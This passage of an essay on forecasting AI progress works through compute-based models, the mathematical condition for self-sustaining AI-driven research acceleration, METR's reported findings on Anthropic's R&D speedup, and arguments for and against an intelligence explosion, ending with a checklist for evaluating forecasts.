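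This proportionality holds only if k is constant. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes trained with the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon within each model family and benchmark, and 95% after they corrected for larger models having too little training data for their size. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and they don't consider evidence from two families decisive.

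The forecast for future computing uses OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, in which growth stays near its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Under these projections, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than under the simple trend. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens in the years of slower growth.

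If the flattening in the test is real, the delays are longer. A version of the model that allows for it delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. Including human researchers in the model has a smaller effect. If their number keeps growing at its old rate, halving the growth of computing slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model leaves out research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up their own improvement without more computing power. Their forecast holds only if experiments are the bottleneck, or only until AI labour starts to make up for a lack of computing power.

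### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Now let AI do some of the research, and hold staff and computing fixed. Suppose capability rises c% for each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency, and research effort rises r% for each 1% gain in capability. Research effort is then proportional to A^(rc). Putting this into Jones's equation gives a growth rate of efficiency proportional to

A^(λrc) × A^(−β) = A^(λrc − β)

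The first factor is the extra help from better AI, and the second is ideas getting harder to find. The growth rate rises as A rises only if λrc is larger than β. Dividing by β gives the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive for self-sustaining acceleration:

(λ/β) × r × c > 1

The left-hand side is the strength of the feedback loop. Automating all AI research wouldn't necessarily produce runaway progress, because if β is large enough, progress slows even at a laboratory staffed entirely by AI when its computing power stops growing.

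With Cunningham and colleagues' return of 1 and their c of about 6.5 (for the exponential of the ECI), the condition requires r to be above 1/6.5, or 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9% per ECI point. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview (the document Anthropic published about that model), the company's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. The researchers compare this with February 2025, 16 ECI points earlier, when the evidence didn't clearly show any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point.

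They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. People are also only one input to research. If staff account for a third of research effort, as in the earlier example, making them four times as productive multiplies effort by only 4^(1/3), or 1.6, which is about 3% per point.

The 9% figure could also be too low for recent points, because it is an average over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If all the benefit came from the last eight points, each of those brought a factor of 4^(1/8), a gain of 19%, and the loop is already strong enough.

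### How much depends on the return

The result is at least as sensitive to the return to research effort. In the table, c is fixed at 6.5, and only the return and the gain per point vary. The figures are calculated from the condition.

| Return to research effort | Gain per ECI point needed | Loop strength at 9% per point | Loop strength at 3% per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% | 0.3 | 0.1 |
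| 1 | 15% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 2.1 | 7% | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year implies a return of 2.1. That return lowers the threshold to about 7%, so the same 9% is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. In fact, 9% is enough at any return above about 1.8, which is well inside the range of published estimates. At 3% per point, even the highest return in the table is too low for self-sustaining acceleration.

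The 2.1 may be unreliable, though. If c is 6.5, a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency should add 15 ECI points a year by itself. But Anthropic took more than a year to gain the 16 points since February 2025, and it presumably used more computing power too. So the tenfold estimate and the 6.5 don't fit together well, and a forecaster who changes one should probably change the other.

A loop can matter a great deal without reaching a strength of 1. Suppose staff and computing alone would make efficiency grow at a rate g, and the loop has strength s. In the long run AI adds s times whatever growth results, so

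total growth = g / (1 − s)

With s = 0.5, growth is twice what it would be without AI's help. It stays at that rate while staff and computing keep growing, and falls back if they stop. In the five-year example with flat staff and computing, a loop of 0.56 (the calibrated value before rounding) raises the gain in efficiency from 6.5-fold to about 16-fold, which is a large increase but still far below 243-fold.

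Above 1, the equation makes efficiency infinite within a finite time. With λ = 1, a return of 2.1 and 9% per point, this takes about five years, even if nobody adds staff or computers. This happens because the equation treats the feedback as instantaneous. In reality, a better algorithm helps with research only after somebody has trained a model with it and put that model to work. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of each feedback cycle rapidly approaches zero, though growth can otherwise still be faster than exponential. If each new generation of models takes at least a few weeks to train and test, the equation's infinite values are meaningless, although its predictions for the early years may be about right.

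### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In November 2026, two months after Cunningham and colleagues' paper, METR published better evidence on how much AI speeds up research. Its staff had spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the report at length. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

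METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This is hard to reconcile with a model in which progress is proportional to the growth of computing. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, "perhaps ≈80%" as quoted in noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* METR also thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

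A doubling of speed doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold, since by the formula above a loop of about 0.5 would produce it. Evidence of self-sustaining acceleration would require progress to keep getting faster while staff and computing stayed the same, and no leading laboratory has tried keeping them the same. METR wrote that it saw no strong diminishing returns, and no bottleneck likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It added that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation and that it wasn't confident in its latest view.

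Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists two further weaknesses that METR acknowledged. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make normal growth afterwards look like acceleration.

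The measured doubling is much smaller than the staff's own estimates of their productivity gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people using the company's best internal model thought they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls, as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the detail of its questions. Even if the 12 were right, it could still be consistent with the doubling, because with staff at a third of research effort, making them 12 times as productive multiplies effort by 12^(1/3), or 2.3.

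### Effort as a choice, a milestone or a count of trials

*GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy from Epoch AI, calculates the future path of computing, which the forecaster has to supply in the models so far. Each year, an imaginary planner who aims to maximize consumption over time decides how much to consume and how much to invest in chips, in hardware and software research, and in ordinary capital. Investment in AI produces effective computing, which automates tasks and raises output, and the planner can then invest part of the extra output in AI. Adjustment costs limit how quickly investment can grow.

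Research effort in GATE therefore depends on its economic return. This makes the model useful for asking how fast a whole economy could automate, and it stops forecasters from assuming more investment than the economy can afford. The model is less suited to the events of 2026, because its planner cares only about consumption and so has no reason to pause for safety. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue the wider benefits of research and so invest too little. GATE also leaves out data, and it represents algorithmic progress as a single number, assuming that improvements work equally well at every scale.

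The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, concentrates on when AI will be able to do the research itself. One of its milestones is a system that can fully automate AI R&D. Once such a system exists, most research effort could come from AI, so the forecast depends heavily on how soon it arrives. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes how the group moved its dates earlier in response to METR's report. Thezvi agrees with the direction of the change but, unlike the group, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50%. Both have the same public evidence, so they must differ mainly in how far they extend a year of faster progress.

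Tom Davidson took a more abstract approach in 2021, in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the research funder Open Philanthropy. It doesn't measure progress at all. Davidson treats the history of AI as a series of failed trials at building human-level AI and asks how likely the next one is to succeed. If the chance on the first trial was 1 in N and n trials have failed, the chance on the next is

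1/(N + n)

A trial can be a calendar year or a fixed percentage rise in the total researcher-years or computing used. This choice can change the forecast a lot. In an invented example where N is 300, if each year since 1956 is a trial, about 70 have failed, and the chance of success in the next ten years is 3%. If each 1% rise in cumulative effort is a trial instead, and 500 have failed, the ten-year chance is 58% if effort keeps tripling every year and 24% if yearly effort stays flat.

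If trials are measured by research effort instead of calendar years, the forecast responds to pauses and booms in research. But the method made more sense in 2021 than it does now. It uses only the fact that nobody has succeeded yet, so it ignores what benchmarks show about how close the field is. It also depends on the chance of success on the first trial, which nobody can measure.

### Arguments for acceleration and for slowdown

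The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), expects AI to keep improving very fast, but without runaway acceleration. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, while Cunningham and colleagues' calibration implies a factor of less than two. Reducing their 9% to 3%, because staff are only part of research, raises that factor to about five, the bottom of Naam's range.

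Noahpinion, the blog that published Naam's essay, summarizes his case in four arguments. OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. Because of diminishing returns, each gain in capability speeds up research by less. Faster progress also needs exponentially more computing and money. The fourth argument is that overall progress showed no sign of accelerating.

METR's report weakens the last argument. As thezvi points out, someone looking only at the public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models, which Naam couldn't have seen. However, METR's evidence comes from one company and relies on that company's own index. The report also supports part of Naam's first argument, since Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers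 and makes few fully autonomous contributions.

Luis Garicano and Alex Imas agree that progress has sped up but find that each unit of it takes more effort than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI are probably getting harder to find, which in Jones's equation means β is above 0. Progress could still accelerate if λrc is larger than β, but their evidence doesn't bear on λrc.

Another argument for slowdown doesn't depend on β. AI may speed up only some parts of building a model, so the other parts limit the overall gain. Suppose training requires two processes that each use one unit of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.1, a 1.8-fold gain. Making it a thousand times as efficient raises the total gain only to about 2-fold. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. To people living through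 it, the first year would look just like the start of a self-sustaining acceleration.

AI helps most with work whose results take little time and compute to check, such as making existing code run faster. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by noahpinion, argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving a famous open problem within about three years. He thinks great persistence can turn up many easy gains in both fields. But a computer can check a formal proof quickly, while testing a new architecture for a large model may require a large training run. So the comparison seems stronger for improving code than for inventing new kinds of model.

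Anthropic has tested research judgement directly by comparing its Claude models' decisions with those of human researchers at points in real projects. Mythos Preview's decisions were better 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. That is a clear improvement in a skill that people often expect AI to lack, although Anthropic was testing its own product.

Computing could grow faster or slower than before. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and this adds to the feedback loop in which AI improves algorithms. But power and capital may run short, and governments may intervene. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-centre projects that local opposition stopped in the first three months of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down in September 2026, according to Scripps News'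 *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

In August 2025 METR asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective computing would triple by 2029. The median expert said 20%, and the median superforecaster said 8%. Just over a year later, METR estimated that the growth rate at Anthropic was already close to double. A tripling may not follow, but forecasts from before 2026 probably gave too little weight to acceleration.

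AI has clearly begun to add to research effort, and present evidence suggests the strength of the feedback loop is more likely below 1 than above it. A plausible change to one input would put it above 1, so relying on a single forecast isn't safe. A forecaster should at least calculate one path in which growth in computing slows and AI helps little, and another in which the loop keeps getting stronger.

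### A checklist for AI forecasts

1. Find out which years the forecaster used. A doubling time of seven months and one of three months put the same milestone two and a half years apart.
2. Write down the path of effort, even if the forecaster didn't, and check whether the money, chips and electricity for it could exist.
3. Run the forecast again with effort growing half as fast, and then with no growth. If the conclusion survives both, the path of effort doesn't matter much.
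4. If effort is likely to change suddenly, look for separate values of λ and β, not only their ratio.
5. Check whether AI's own work counts as research effort. If it doesn't, the forecast may be too slow. If it does, look for the assumed gain in research from each gain in capability, and try a third of it and twice as much.
6. Give measured progress more weight than researchers' estimates of their own speed, and find out whether the measure covers only tasks that are easy to check.
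7. Ask how long one trip around the feedback loop takes. A forecast of explosive growth within months needs new models to arrive faster and faster.
8. Ask what result within the next year would count against the forecast. If a laboratory stopped adding staff and computers and its progress hardly slowed, for example, that would be strong evidence against a forecast in which computing sets the pace.
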